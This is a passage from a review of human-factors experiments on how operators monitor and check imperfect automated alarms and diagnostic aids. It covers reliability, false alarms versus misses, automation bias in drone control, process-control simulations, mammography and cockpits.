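Students with the two best alarms spent the most time looking at the tracking task, but they did not track any better. In the third block, the five groups' tracking errors were within about five points of each other, and the manual group had the lowest error. Fuel management didn't differ between the groups either. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that the students were already tracking as well as they could, so extra attention didn't help. If so, they could have spent more time on the gauges while doing almost no worse on the other tasks. Moray defends operators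 who look away on the grounds that other tasks need their attention, but that defence would apply only weakly to these students.

The 68.75% group was the only one whose tracking got worse, with its error rising from 117.6 to 126.9 while its attention moved to the gauges. Onnasch and colleagues attribute this decline to the students' effort to make up for a poor alarm. They think these students favoured tracking at first and shifted their attention to the gauges once they discovered how much the alarm missed.

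This explanation doesn't account for the group's early lead in tracking, because at the start of the first block no student knew how reliable the alarm was. Some of that lead may have been chance in which 13 students ended up in the group, and some of the later decline may have been a return to the average. The shift in gaze is better evidence than the tracking scores that this group's alarm had a drawback. That is relevant to Wickens and Dixon's claim that aids below about 70% reliability are not worth having, but even this group had a much higher joint detection rate than the students who worked alone, and by the end it was tracking about as well as they were.

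Onnasch and colleagues warn against applying the results to aviation, where designers accept false alarms to avoid misses. They think factory inspection is closer to what they tested. They also doubt that people could keep up the effort of compensating for a poor alarm for much longer than the half hour that the students in their study worked.

### Three displays at once

In all the experiments so far, each participant worked with one automated system at a time. Many real operators supervise several, and it makes sense for them to look most at the one that fails most. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people do this. Its 96 participants watched three automated displays in a simulation of drone control. The displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and each participant worked under both low and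 high workload.

Participants divided their gaze almost equally among the three displays throughout the experiment. They also detected failures about equally well at all three levels of reliability. They detected fewer failures when they were busier. The type of error had an even clearer effect than workload, with participants overlooking the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

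An equal split is far from the adjustment for reliability that the square-root rule gives. Suppose the three displays had the same number of cases to handle, and errors on each were equally harmful and persisted until someone looked. The 70% display would then go wrong six times as often as the 95% one, so the operator should look at it √6, or about 2.4, times as often. But an equal split is close to what would follow from Bagheri and Jamieson's model if only the *share* of failures caught on each display counted.

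Foroughi and colleagues interpret their results as support for system-wide trust, the idea that people by default form one level of trust for a whole set of automated devices. This theory predicts that people will look at the displays equally, but equal looking isn't direct evidence of equal trust. People might know that one display is worse and still check all three in turn, because a fixed routine is easier to follow than one weighted toward the worse display.

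Researchers in this field often infer trust from gaze. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, describes more frequent looking at automation as a sign of lower trust. But gaze also changes for reasons unrelated to trust. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, reanalysed an experiment in which students tracked a target, answered radio messages and monitored gauges with an automated aid. When the target moved at 0.12 hertz instead of 0.06, the students attended less to the gauges, and their gaze was less likely to leave the tracking task. The aid was 70% reliable in both conditions, meaning that 28 of its 40 alarms were real. A researcher who saw only the gaze data might conclude that the students had come to trust the aid more.

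### When the automation does the steering

The clearest effect of reliability on gaze comes from an experiment with a much bigger difference in reliability. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack (2025) automated the tracking task and left the gauges, fuel and radio to the participant. Each of the 48 participants worked with automation that never failed, with automation that failed 50% of the time, and without automation. When the automation failed, the participant had to take over with the joystick.

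When the automation was fully reliable, people looked at the tracking task about half as often as when they steered by hand, averaging 234 fixations instead of 476. The largest shift was to the fuel display, where fixations rose from 345 to 513, and people performed better on the other tasks.

With the unreliable automation, people made 465 fixations on the tracking task, which was not significantly different from manual steering. Some of these were unavoidable, because people have to look while they steer. But if they had looked as much as in manual work during the half of the time when they were steering, and as little as with perfect automation during the other half, they would have made about 355. They seem to have kept watching while the automation worked, probably because they knew that it could hand back control at any moment. Performance on the other tasks was no better than in manual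 work. As with the 68.75% alarm in Berlin, the automation did a good part of the job but hardly reduced how much people looked.

Stasch and Mack were mainly interested in cognitive control modes. In a stable mode, a person concentrates on one goal and ignores distractions, while in a flexible mode, the person switches easily between tasks. The researchers tried to produce the stable mode by describing stormy weather and telling participants to put tracking first, and the flexible mode by describing good weather and telling them that all tasks were equally important. After each trial, participants received a score that rewarded few gaze switches between tasks in stormy weather and many in good weather.

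When tracking was fully automatic and never went wrong, people in the stable mode still looked at it 281 times on average, about 50% more than the 188 times in the flexible mode, because they believed it was important. In the SEEV model, this is the value term counteracting the expectancy term. The scoring complicates this interpretation because it directly rewarded people for moving their eyes in the way Stasch and Mack wanted to study. The experiment does show that instructions and incentives can change how much people look at automation even when its reliability stays the same.

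Once automation failed, the stable mode had an advantage. In the first two seconds after taking over, people who were giving priority to tracking steered more accurately. They did worse on the gauges, fuel and radio as a result.

### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in competing work explain part of the disagreement. When people have nothing else to do, they can watch the gauges constantly, so reliability doesn't affect how often they look. Parasuraman and colleagues found close to perfect detection in that case. As other tasks are added, people have a reason to look at the automation less. In the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, higher workload lowered detection, while reliability hardly changed it. A study that finds no effect of reliability may therefore have given people too little competing work, or so much that they could not watch a less reliable system more closely.

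Mind wandering is a less likely reason that people look away from reliable automation. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment with 16 people at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, found that mind wandering did not depend on reliability, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

It may also matter whether reliability varies between people or between displays. Students in the Berlin experiment only had to notice whether the alarm missed a lot or very little, while participants watching three displays had to keep a separate count for each one. People could be good at the first task and poor at the second. They might adjust their checking to how often anything goes wrong, without keeping track of which display it was. In that case, participants in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment would have looked at all the displays more if all of them had been less reliable.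 None of these experiments varied both the average reliability and the differences between displays, so this remains a guess.

A person can respond to differences in reliability when they experience them one after another. The participants in Stasch and Mack's experiment experienced all three kinds of tracking at different times, and their gaze changed a great deal. But their task made failure obvious because the target drifted and they had to steer, whereas a gauge fault that the automation misses may come and go unnoticed.

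That makes reliability slow to learn. In half an hour, the best alarm in the Berlin experiment missed three malfunctions and the next best missed six. A student who caught about half of them would have known of two or three failures, or even fewer, and would not have been told about the rest. It isn't surprising that these two groups looked at the gauges in much the same way. The 68.75% alarm missed 15, and only its users visibly changed their behaviour.

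More time with the automation may help, as it did for Bagheri and Jamieson's participants, but it doesn't always. In a 2007 study by Bailey and Scerbo that Onnasch and colleagues describe, people monitored automation that was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable in three sessions of about 100 minutes. They missed more failures as reliability rose, and the extra experience did not change this. At 99.7% reliability, failures are so rare that people have very little to learn from, even in a long session.

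Finally, the studies use different measures, and a change in detection or looking time doesn't necessarily mean that people sample more or less often. Information requests are a less ambiguous measure of sampling. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation by Schuler (2024), collected 22 studies in which people worked with imperfect alarms while doing another task. Few of the studies recorded how often people checked an alarm against raw data, but the results of those that did agree with the gaze results from single systems. The share of alarms that people checked fell by about five percentage points for every ten-point rise in positive predictive value, and the share of silences they checked fell by about nine points for every ten-point rise in negative predictive value.

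The first slope comes from three papers and the second from two, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Schuler found no relation between checking and overall accuracy, again using only two papers. Overall accuracy combines errors that call for checking at different times, so people's checking might be unrelated to it even if they adjust their checking sensibly.

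## Do missed events and false alarms change checking in different ways?

Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance implies that misses should reduce operators' reliance on the alarm's silence, so they watch the raw data when nothing has sounded. False alarms should instead reduce compliance, so operators respond to alarms late or not at all. In the strict form of the hypothesis, misses don't affect compliance and false alarms don't affect reliance. An operator whose alarm never misses anything would therefore have no reason to watch the raw data during silence, even if false alarms were frequent.

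Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers typically accept more false alarms to guard against misses. If false alarms also make people check when the alarm is silent, that choice has greater drawbacks than it seems to.

### Where drone pilots looked

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested the prediction by recording where student pilots looked. Each of the 39 pilots flew a simulated drone, searched its camera image for camouflaged targets and monitored gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The rest had alarms that Wickens and colleagues called 60% reliable, because each made four errors over the ten failures. The false-alarm-prone version gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while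 the miss-prone version gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Looking time on the gauges | Looking time on the camera image | Delay before looking at the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 50.0% | 19 s |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 58.7% | 4.5 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 11.3% | 56.4% | 16 s |
| Miss-prone | 18.6% | 45.5% | 4.0 s |

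The looking times come from quiet periods and the delays from busy ones. Each delay starts at the alert, or at the failure itself for pilots without an alarm.

The results matched both parts of Meyer's prediction. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent less time on the camera image so they could watch the gauges, but they looked promptly when the alarm sounded. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone version took 16 seconds to look, almost as long as pilots with no alarm. By the counts above, 9 of its 12 alarms were real, compared with 7 of 8 for the miss-prone version. That is a small difference to make pilots take four times as long, and some of the delay may come from what they knew in advance.

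Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alarm. The alarm caught seven failures and left only three for the pilots to find, so under the square-root rule they should have looked about half as often as pilots with no alarm. Despite looking more, they detected only 58% of failures in busy periods, compared with 92% for pilots without an alarm. But the groups were small, and the difference in gaze is significant only on a one-sided test. In the Berlin experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, people with the worst alarm looked about as much as people with no alarm, which is perhaps the safer conclusion here too.

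The results for the alarm prone to false alarms fit the strict hypothesis less well. That alarm missed only one failure, yet pilots using it spent twice as much time looking at the gauges as pilots with the perfect alarm. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made these pilots distrust the whole system.

### Do false alarms reduce reliance too?

Two earlier drone experiments, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006), had suggested this. Misses affected only reliance, while false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance. The measures were too insensitive to settle the matter, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed a more sensitive test, which they reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published as a journal article in 2007.

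In the new test, 32 students tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the system failed in half of them. For one group, the alarm sounded in all 40 trials with a failure and in 32 of the 40 without, so silence always meant the system was working. For another, it sounded in only 8 of the 40 trials with a failure and never in the others, so an alarm always meant a failure. The other students had a perfect alarm or none.

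Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect one (0.41 seconds), while the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds. But the false-alarm group also tracked badly before any alarm had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and no more than 131 for students with a perfect alarm or none. They were apparently watching the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure.

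Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. Frequent alarms may disrupt other work. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may do more damage to trust in the system as a whole. Or people may look at the gauge early so they can judge the next alarm faster, though Dixon and colleagues doubt this because the false-alarm group was slow to respond.

The experiment's design supports it more than they allow. The false-alarm-prone alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds into the trial. The time counted as silence was therefore mostly a short wait for an alarm that the student would then have to verify. The gauge's safe range also changed at the start of every trial, so it made sense to work it out before the alarm sounded. An operator whose alarm sounds falsely twice a month has much less reason to prepare this way, so the result may not apply to such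 alarms.

Researchers also disagree about whether reliance and compliance come from one mental process or several. Dixon and colleagues conceded that their data couldn't rule out a single process, such as a general level of trust. Stephen Rice tested this in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009) using state-trace analysis. If one quantity governs both behaviours, any two alarms that produce the same compliance should also produce the same reliance. Rice varied the reliability of an aid and the kind of error it made, and found that a single process could not explain the results. Rice and Hunt reached the same conclusion in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009).

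That supports Meyer's distinction but not the strict hypothesis. Reliance and compliance can be different things even if false alarms affect both.

### Ignoring alarms and matching them

People who hear many false alarms may stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues studied it in four experiments with 256 students in all. They ran a simulated chemical plant, deciding which containers needed rework while doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. An alarm flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. Each student worked at one positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9). Students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the alarm's true numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and a correct order earned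 1.5.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no raw data to check. By the second block of trials, they responded to about 16% of alarms when the predictive value was 0.1, and to nearly all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. Most students (35 of 56) used extreme responding, treating at least 90% of alarms the same way. At the lower values, the averages nonetheless look like probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the same share of alarms as are real. Of the 35 students at the three lowest values, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered practically all of them.

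Suppose that 100 alarms sound and 30 are real. Someone who ignores them all makes 70 correct decisions. Someone who matches answers 30, with no means of telling which are real. On average, 9 of those 30 will be real, and 49 of the 70 ignored alarms will be false, so this person makes only 58 correct decisions. With the points that Manzey and colleagues awarded, the strategies earn the following per 100 alarms:

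| Positive predictive value | Ignore every alarm | Match | Answer every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 160 | 128 | −160 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 32 | −80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −80 | 32 | 80 |
| 0.9 | −160 | 128 | 160 |

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are correct never earns more than the better of two simpler policies, answering every alarm or answering none. This holds even when the two errors have different costs, though the costs can change which policy is better. If 30% of alarms are correct, answering every alarm would be best if missing a faulty container cost more than about 2.3 times as much as an unnecessary response.

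So students who ignored the alarm were often doing the best they could with a bad one, and students at the three lowest values also completed more orders. They didn't necessarily distrust the alarm much. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), Wiczorek and Manzey analysed data from what appear to be the same 56 students. Responses varied with how reliable the students thought the alarm was, and trust ratings did not explain that link. Trust was lowest at 0.5, where the alarm was least predictable, rather than at 0.1, where students ignored it most.

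Matching may be more common in other experiments. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton that Manzey and colleagues describe, most people used a form of matching, and only about 10% responded in an extreme way.

### When people can check

Manzey and colleagues then gave 80 other students access to the raw data. A check took about 8 seconds, always revealed the container's true state, and interrupted work on the orders. The researchers expected checking to peak at a predictive value of 0.5, where an alarm leaves the most uncertainty, and to fall as the value approached 0.1 or 0.9.

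Checking was the most common response in every group where 10% to 70% of alarms were true, with no significant differences between those groups. It fell only when 90% were true. The cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms because many are false, almost vanished. When 10% or 30% of alarms were true, only 2 of 32 students ignored more than half of them. As a result, students made better decisions when most alarms were false than when most were true. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when 10% were true and to 87% when 90% were true.

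Checking at low values wasn't very wasteful, although Manzey and colleagues call it "over-checking". At 0.1, about 42 alarms sounded per 100 containers, and 4 were real. A student who checked them all instead of ignoring them all would correct 4 decisions and gain 16 points. But students at the three lowest values completed about 14 fewer orders per block than students in the experiment without checks, which lost them 21 points. This comparison is rough because it averages three groups, but it suggests that checking at 0.1 came close to breaking even. At 0.5, checking every alarm would correct about 26 decisions and gain more than 100 points.

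Students treated the same risk differently depending on the kind of error, although the penalties were equal. When an alarm had a 90% chance of being real, they mostly accepted the 10% chance of responding to a false alarm. When it had a 10% chance of being real, they mostly refused the risk of ignoring a real one. They were also wary when there was no alarm. If 2% of silent cases were missed events, almost nobody checked, but if 7% were, students checked about 40% of silent cases.

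These figures are evidence against a strong effect of false alarms on reliance. The students with the most false alarms checked least often when the alarm was silent, because its silence was nearly always correct. The result may differ from Dixon and colleagues' because of the task. Here the raw data were behind a menu and each container was new, so nobody could prepare for an alarm by looking early.

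The remaining two experiments, with 60 students each, made checking more burdensome in different ways. In one, students had to inspect two readings, which lengthened a check to about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less, particularly when the alarm was silent, but the pattern across predictive values hardly changed. Only 3 of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

In the other, students also had to exchange coolant in a series of tanks, and this extra task had a much larger effect. They complied with most alarms without checking when the probability that an alarm was true was 0.7, and ignored most when it was 0.1, where 3 of 12 students ignored more than 90%. They mainly checked only at 0.3 and 0.5. This is closer to the predicted hump but still not symmetrical, because students checked much more at 0.3 than at 0.7 even though the uncertainty is the same. When silence was wrong 7% of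 the time, they now checked only about 9% of silent cases.

Lengthening a check from 8 to 14 seconds and adding the coolant task increased the points students gave up per check by roughly the same factor. The longer check took 1.75 times as long. With the coolant task added, students earned about 1.8 times as many points per block from their other work, so they gave up correspondingly more for each second spent checking. Yet they cut back sharply on checking only when they had the extra task. They may have been responding more to how busy they felt than to the points they gave up.

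The reluctance to miss something also depends on how people understand the task. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students look for the digit 3 in a blurry image, with advice from an aid. Students lost 2 points for taking a second look and 10 for a wrong answer. The points were the same for everyone, but half of the students believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the rest believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

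Students took more second looks when they thought they were screening for cancer, and the increase was mainly among those whose aid was prone to false alarms. These students rechecked often whether the aid reported a target or not, which looks like the spillover that Dixon and colleagues found. Students with a miss-prone aid mainly rechecked when it reported no target, as Meyer's hypothesis predicts. But the statistical test for a joint effect of risk, aid and type of output was not significant, so the evidence that risk causes the spillover is weak. Even when both types of output were right 80% of the time, students rechecked more often when the aid reported no target. Wiczorek and Meyer think that people particularly dislike missing an event, which would also explain the uneven checking in the chemical plant.

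### When experts accept silence

Misses can reduce reliance only if people know about them. A loud alarm and a red screen alerted the drone pilots to each failure they had overlooked. Dixon and colleagues' students got feedback after every trial, and Manzey and colleagues' students saw the exact figures. But a doctor who reads mammograms (breast X-rays) may not learn of a missed cancer for years.

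Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancerous. Eugenio Alberdi and his colleagues studied R2 ImageChecker M100, a program from the early 2000s that analysed digitised film, so their figures describe an older kind of software. Film readers were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the program's marks. If they had always done so, a missing mark would not have affected their search.

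In one mammography study, a detection program's failure to mark cancers seems to have made readers much more likely to miss them. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 experienced readers 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, along with the program's output. They chose the cases so that the program had marked the wrong place or nothing at all in 20 of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same cases without the output. In the cancer cases where the program had marked nothing, readers without the output detected 46% of the cancers and readers with it detected only 21%.

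The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the unaided group only after seeing how badly the aided readers had done. The aided readers had also used the program in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers. In this study it missed two-thirds, and the researchers had tried to hide the change. The readers may have trusted the absence of an alert about as much as their experience justified, in which case the result is better evidence of the effect of an unannounced drop in reliability than of carelessness.

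Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, avoided the problem of comparing different readers by reanalysing the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had seen every case both with and without the program. From 2,889 reports on 59 cancers, they worked out which features each reader had noticed. Readers were more likely to detect a cancerous feature if the program marked it and less likely if it didn't. False marks also made them more likely to classify harmless features as cancer.

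The program appeared to help weaker readers with relatively easy cancers and hinder the best readers with difficult ones. These effects nearly cancelled out. For the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, readers called the patient back because of the actual cancer in 1,242 of 2,142 readings without the program and in 1,254 with it. The lack of a significant average effect in the original trial does not necessarily mean that readers ignored the marks.

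Alberdi and colleagues mention overreliance, the mental effort of dealing with the marks, and shifts in how suspicious a feature had to look before readers acted on it as possible reasons. Neither study tracked the readers' eyes. The readers' reports show which features they noted, but not whether they searched unmarked films less thoroughly or looked at a cancer and judged it harmless.

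## How much evidence do people check before accepting an automated diagnosis?

After receiving a diagnosis, an operator has to decide how much evidence to look at before acting on it. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology could measure how much operators looked at, which the mammography studies couldn't do, because the Berlin simulation hides each reading until the operator clicks on it.

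### A simulation that logs every check

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep the cabin air within set limits without help until something breaks, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. Then a master alarm comes on and an automated aid names the fault. The operator picks a repair order from a menu, and the repair takes 60 seconds. If the order was wrong, the alarm stays on and the operator has to keep controlling the faulty subsystem by hand until they find the right one.

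To check the diagnosis, the operator can click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph of recent values. Each click shows one reading for 10 seconds. Meanwhile, the operator also has to note the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a connection icon whenever it appears.

Each fault has its own symptoms, so researchers can work out in advance which readings someone needs in order to verify a diagnosis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish relevant readings, which are useful for checking a diagnosis, from necessary ones, which a person must see to confirm it unambiguously. The simplest faults have two necessary readings, and the middling ones have three or four. For the hardest faults, the operator needs two readings and must also make two adjustments to the system, because two different faults look alike until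 the operator sees how the system responds. The click log then gives a score for each diagnosis:

Verification score = necessary steps taken / necessary steps

A score of 1 means full verification. The standard follows Moray and Inagaki's idea of comparing what people sample with what they should sample. But it leaves out the operator's other work, so a lower score doesn't prove complacency as they define it.

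The score can also understate how useful a partial check is. Confirming a diagnosis takes every necessary reading, but one contradictory reading is enough to reject it. Someone who opens half of the readings can't confirm a correct diagnosis, but has a fair chance of catching a wrong one.

### Meeting failures before they matter

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used AutoCAMS to test whether people check more if they have seen the aid fail. They warned all 24 participants that the aid could make mistakes. During training, half received only correct diagnoses, while the other half also received some false ones. Everyone then worked with an aid that was reliable for some time before it gave a wrong diagnosis.

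Participants who had only heard the warning checked the aid's diagnoses less thoroughly than those who had seen it fail, though neither group verified everything. Five participants (21%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. They had generally checked less than the others during the earlier faults, when the aid was right. Five errors are too few to tell whether the training prevented any, so there is stronger evidence that it increased checking than that it made people safer.

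The extra checking was also limited to times when the aid reported a fault. In a 2006 report on the same kind of training, the researchers noted that people who had received false diagnoses did not look at the system any more than others did while the aid was reporting no fault.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students on ten faults and warned them all that the diagnostic aid might fail. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for about half of the students and reported every fault for the rest. The experimenter made sure that the first group knew about the misses. Over the next 100 minutes, 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

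This time the training affected how much students checked while the aid was silent. In the two minutes before a fault, those who had experienced missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only heard the warning. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of the first group (about 2 of 11) overlooked it, compared with 80% of the warned group (about 8 of 10), a significant difference despite the small numbers. The difference had disappeared by the second miss, which 18% and 22% overlooked. After one real miss, the warned students seem to have become more careful than the warning had made them.

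Experiencing missed alarms did not make students check diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of the students (17 of 23) accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted the diagnosis.

The two experiments fit Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance fairly well. False diagnoses made people check diagnoses, and missed faults made them check when the system reported no fault. There was no sign that either type of error affected the other type of checking, but with about a dozen people in each group, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

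It is harder to explain why 21% of people accepted a wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 74% in the other. Earlier experience of false diagnoses, which half of the people in the first experiment had and nobody in the second did, can't be the whole reason. Even if all five errors in the first experiment came from the 12 people without that experience, their error rate would have been 42%, still well below 74%. The particular fault may also have mattered, since some wrong diagnoses are easier to spot than others.

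Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010) first reported a larger experiment that gives better evidence on the effect of experience. In it, 88 engineering students used an AutoCAMS aid whose last diagnosis of the session was wrong. For half of the students, its first diagnosis was also wrong. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before.

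Among the students who worked for the full two hours, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings for correct diagnoses, and the others opened 92.0%. The gap did not close over the session, even though the aid was right 20 times in a row. In this experiment, a single early failure was also followed by far fewer errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is true if preventing it means eliminating it rather than reducing it.

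### Wrong advice in the cockpit

Research on pilots had found high rates of commission errors well before the AutoCAMS experiments. In a 1992 study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, crews in a flight simulator responded to signs of an engine fire. An electronic checklist recommended shutting down an engine that other indications suggested they should keep running. Of the crews using it, 75% shut that engine down, compared with 25% of crews using a paper checklist. The crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before deciding, which is a rough sign that they had checked less. Each group had only a few crews, though, so one or two different decisions would have changed the percentages substantially.

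Mosier, Skitka and Heers followed this up in 1998 with a study of professional pilots who flew aircraft with computer-display instruments. The automation falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine indications were normal, and every pilot who received the report shut the engine down. But no pilots flew the same scenarios without the automation, so the experiment can't show how many of the pilots' errors the automation caused.

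When these pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there. Pilots' accounts are therefore poor evidence of what they checked. The study also found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked more.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added a group without automation in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students flew a basic simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the gauges. The researchers told the students that the gauges were 100% reliable and that the aid could be wrong, so a student who saw the two disagree knew which to trust. Yet when the aid gave wrong advice, students made commission errors about 65% of the time.

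That figure has no exact counterpart among the students without an aid, because they had no wrong advice to follow. *Automation*, a report on the experiment, gives their accuracy as 97% on six events where the aid failed the students who had one, which shows that the gauges were easy enough to use.

The same report puts accuracy at 88.67% with the aid and 83.68% without it, but describes these figures in one place as covering all events and in another as covering only those where the aid was right. If they cover all events, the aid improved joint performance, but if they cover only those where it was right, it may have made joint performance slightly worse. In the second case, a gain of 5 points on the 88% of events where the aid was right would add 4.4 points to overall accuracy. A drop of about 37 points on the other 12% would cancel that gain, and an error rate near 65% on those events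 suggests a drop at least that large.

None of these experiments recorded which instruments people looked at, except through what the crews said aloud in the 1992 experiment. The results show that people often act on wrong advice when good evidence is in front of them, but not how much of that evidence they check first.

### Harder checks and harder decisions

If people weigh the effort of checking against its value, they should skip more when a check takes more steps. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found a small effect of this kind in the first of their two experiments. They gave each of 42 engineering students one of three versions of the AutoCAMS aid. The first version only named the fault, the second also listed what to do, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Another 14 students worked without an aid.

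Students with an aid took 93.5% of the necessary steps on average: 97.6% for the simplest faults, 93.1% for the moderately difficult ones and 91.1% for the hardest. Over two hours they opened fewer of the relevant readings but kept opening about the same share of the necessary ones. They seem to have learned which readings they could skip. This is closer to what Moray called eutactic sampling than to carelessness.

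This makes the 60% in the missed-alarm experiment harder to interpret. That figure was a share of relevant readings, and those students may not have needed some of the readings they left unopened. The 60% and the 93.5% aren't directly comparable, and the gap probably exaggerates how differently the two sets of students behaved.

Students whose aid carried out the repairs took about 21 seconds to send a repair order for the right fault. The other two groups took about 28 seconds, although all three received the same diagnoses. For the hardest faults, the faster group usually opened the readings but skipped the adjustments. They had never needed to make adjustments during a repair, so they may have been less ready to make them when checking a diagnosis.

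Even so, they were not noticeably worse at catching an error. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 5 of these 14 students accepted it, compared with 6 and 7 in the other two groups. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The fault was therefore not especially difficult, and the aid's wrong diagnosis is the most likely reason so many of the others got it wrong.

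Even so, the students with an aid did better overall. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and one incorrectly. The 42 students who used it got nearly all of the 18 right, and 24 of them caught the aid's mistake. They were right about 98% of the time, compared with about 91% for students without an aid. Accepting the aid's diagnoses would have been worse than working without it only if its rare mistakes did several times as much harm as the mistakes students made on their own.

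The decision can be difficult even when the evidence takes no effort to reach. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 university students decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Some shapes were easy to classify and others were borderline. In separate sessions, the students worked alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, or with one that was right 50% of the time. The aid's suggestion appeared above the shape, so the students could check it just by looking at the shape.

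Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the suggestion made people's decisions more efficient. For any time *t* after the shape appears, let *F*(*t*) be the share of responses that have already come in. Their measure, the capacity coefficient, is

*C*(*t*) = ln *F*(*t*) without the aid / ln *F*(*t*) with the aid

If half the responses arrive within 600 milliseconds without the aid and 70% do with it, the coefficient at 600 milliseconds is −0.69/−0.36, or about 1.9. Values above 1 mean decisions are more efficient with the aid, and values below 1 mean they are less efficient.

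When the suggestion was correct, the coefficient was generally about 1, so even good advice did not make people faster than they were alone. When Zhang and colleagues compared the times of all correct responses, students were significantly slower with the 50% aid than with none. This makes sense because an aid that is right half the time gives no information in a choice between two categories, but still takes time to read. With the 82% aid, students were about 15 milliseconds slower than alone on easy shapes and 1 millisecond faster on difficult ones. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the change between easy and difficult shapes was part of a significant interaction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that aids can help more in difficult tasks.

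In a second experiment, the researchers randomly mixed aids of different reliability from trial to trial. Performance then depended less on the aid's reliability and more on whether the current suggestion was correct. Students may have found it too hard to keep track of how good each aid was when the aid kept changing.

Zhang and colleagues excluded four students from the analysis of the first experiment, which limits what it can show about overreliance. The students were excluded for not engaging with the task because they were right less than half of the time on difficult shapes when the 82% aid was wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, they had followed the aid's wrong suggestions more than half of the time. Some may have been inattentive, but people who rely too heavily on an aid would get the same scores.

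### Unopened evidence and discounted evidence

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick identified two ways a person can end up following wrong advice. The person may never look for the evidence against it, or may find that evidence and give it too little weight. Making checks quicker might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

The AutoCAMS log can show which readings a person never opened and so could not have considered. In the missed-alarm experiment, about 80% of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not opened every relevant reading. That doesn't prove that incomplete checking caused their mistakes, because they may have opened a reading that contradicted the diagnosis and still accepted it.

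If students had opened a random 60% of the readings, at most about 40% of students would have missed the contradiction, but 74% accepted the diagnosis. Either students tended to skip the readings that mattered most, or some opened a contradictory reading and did not act on it.

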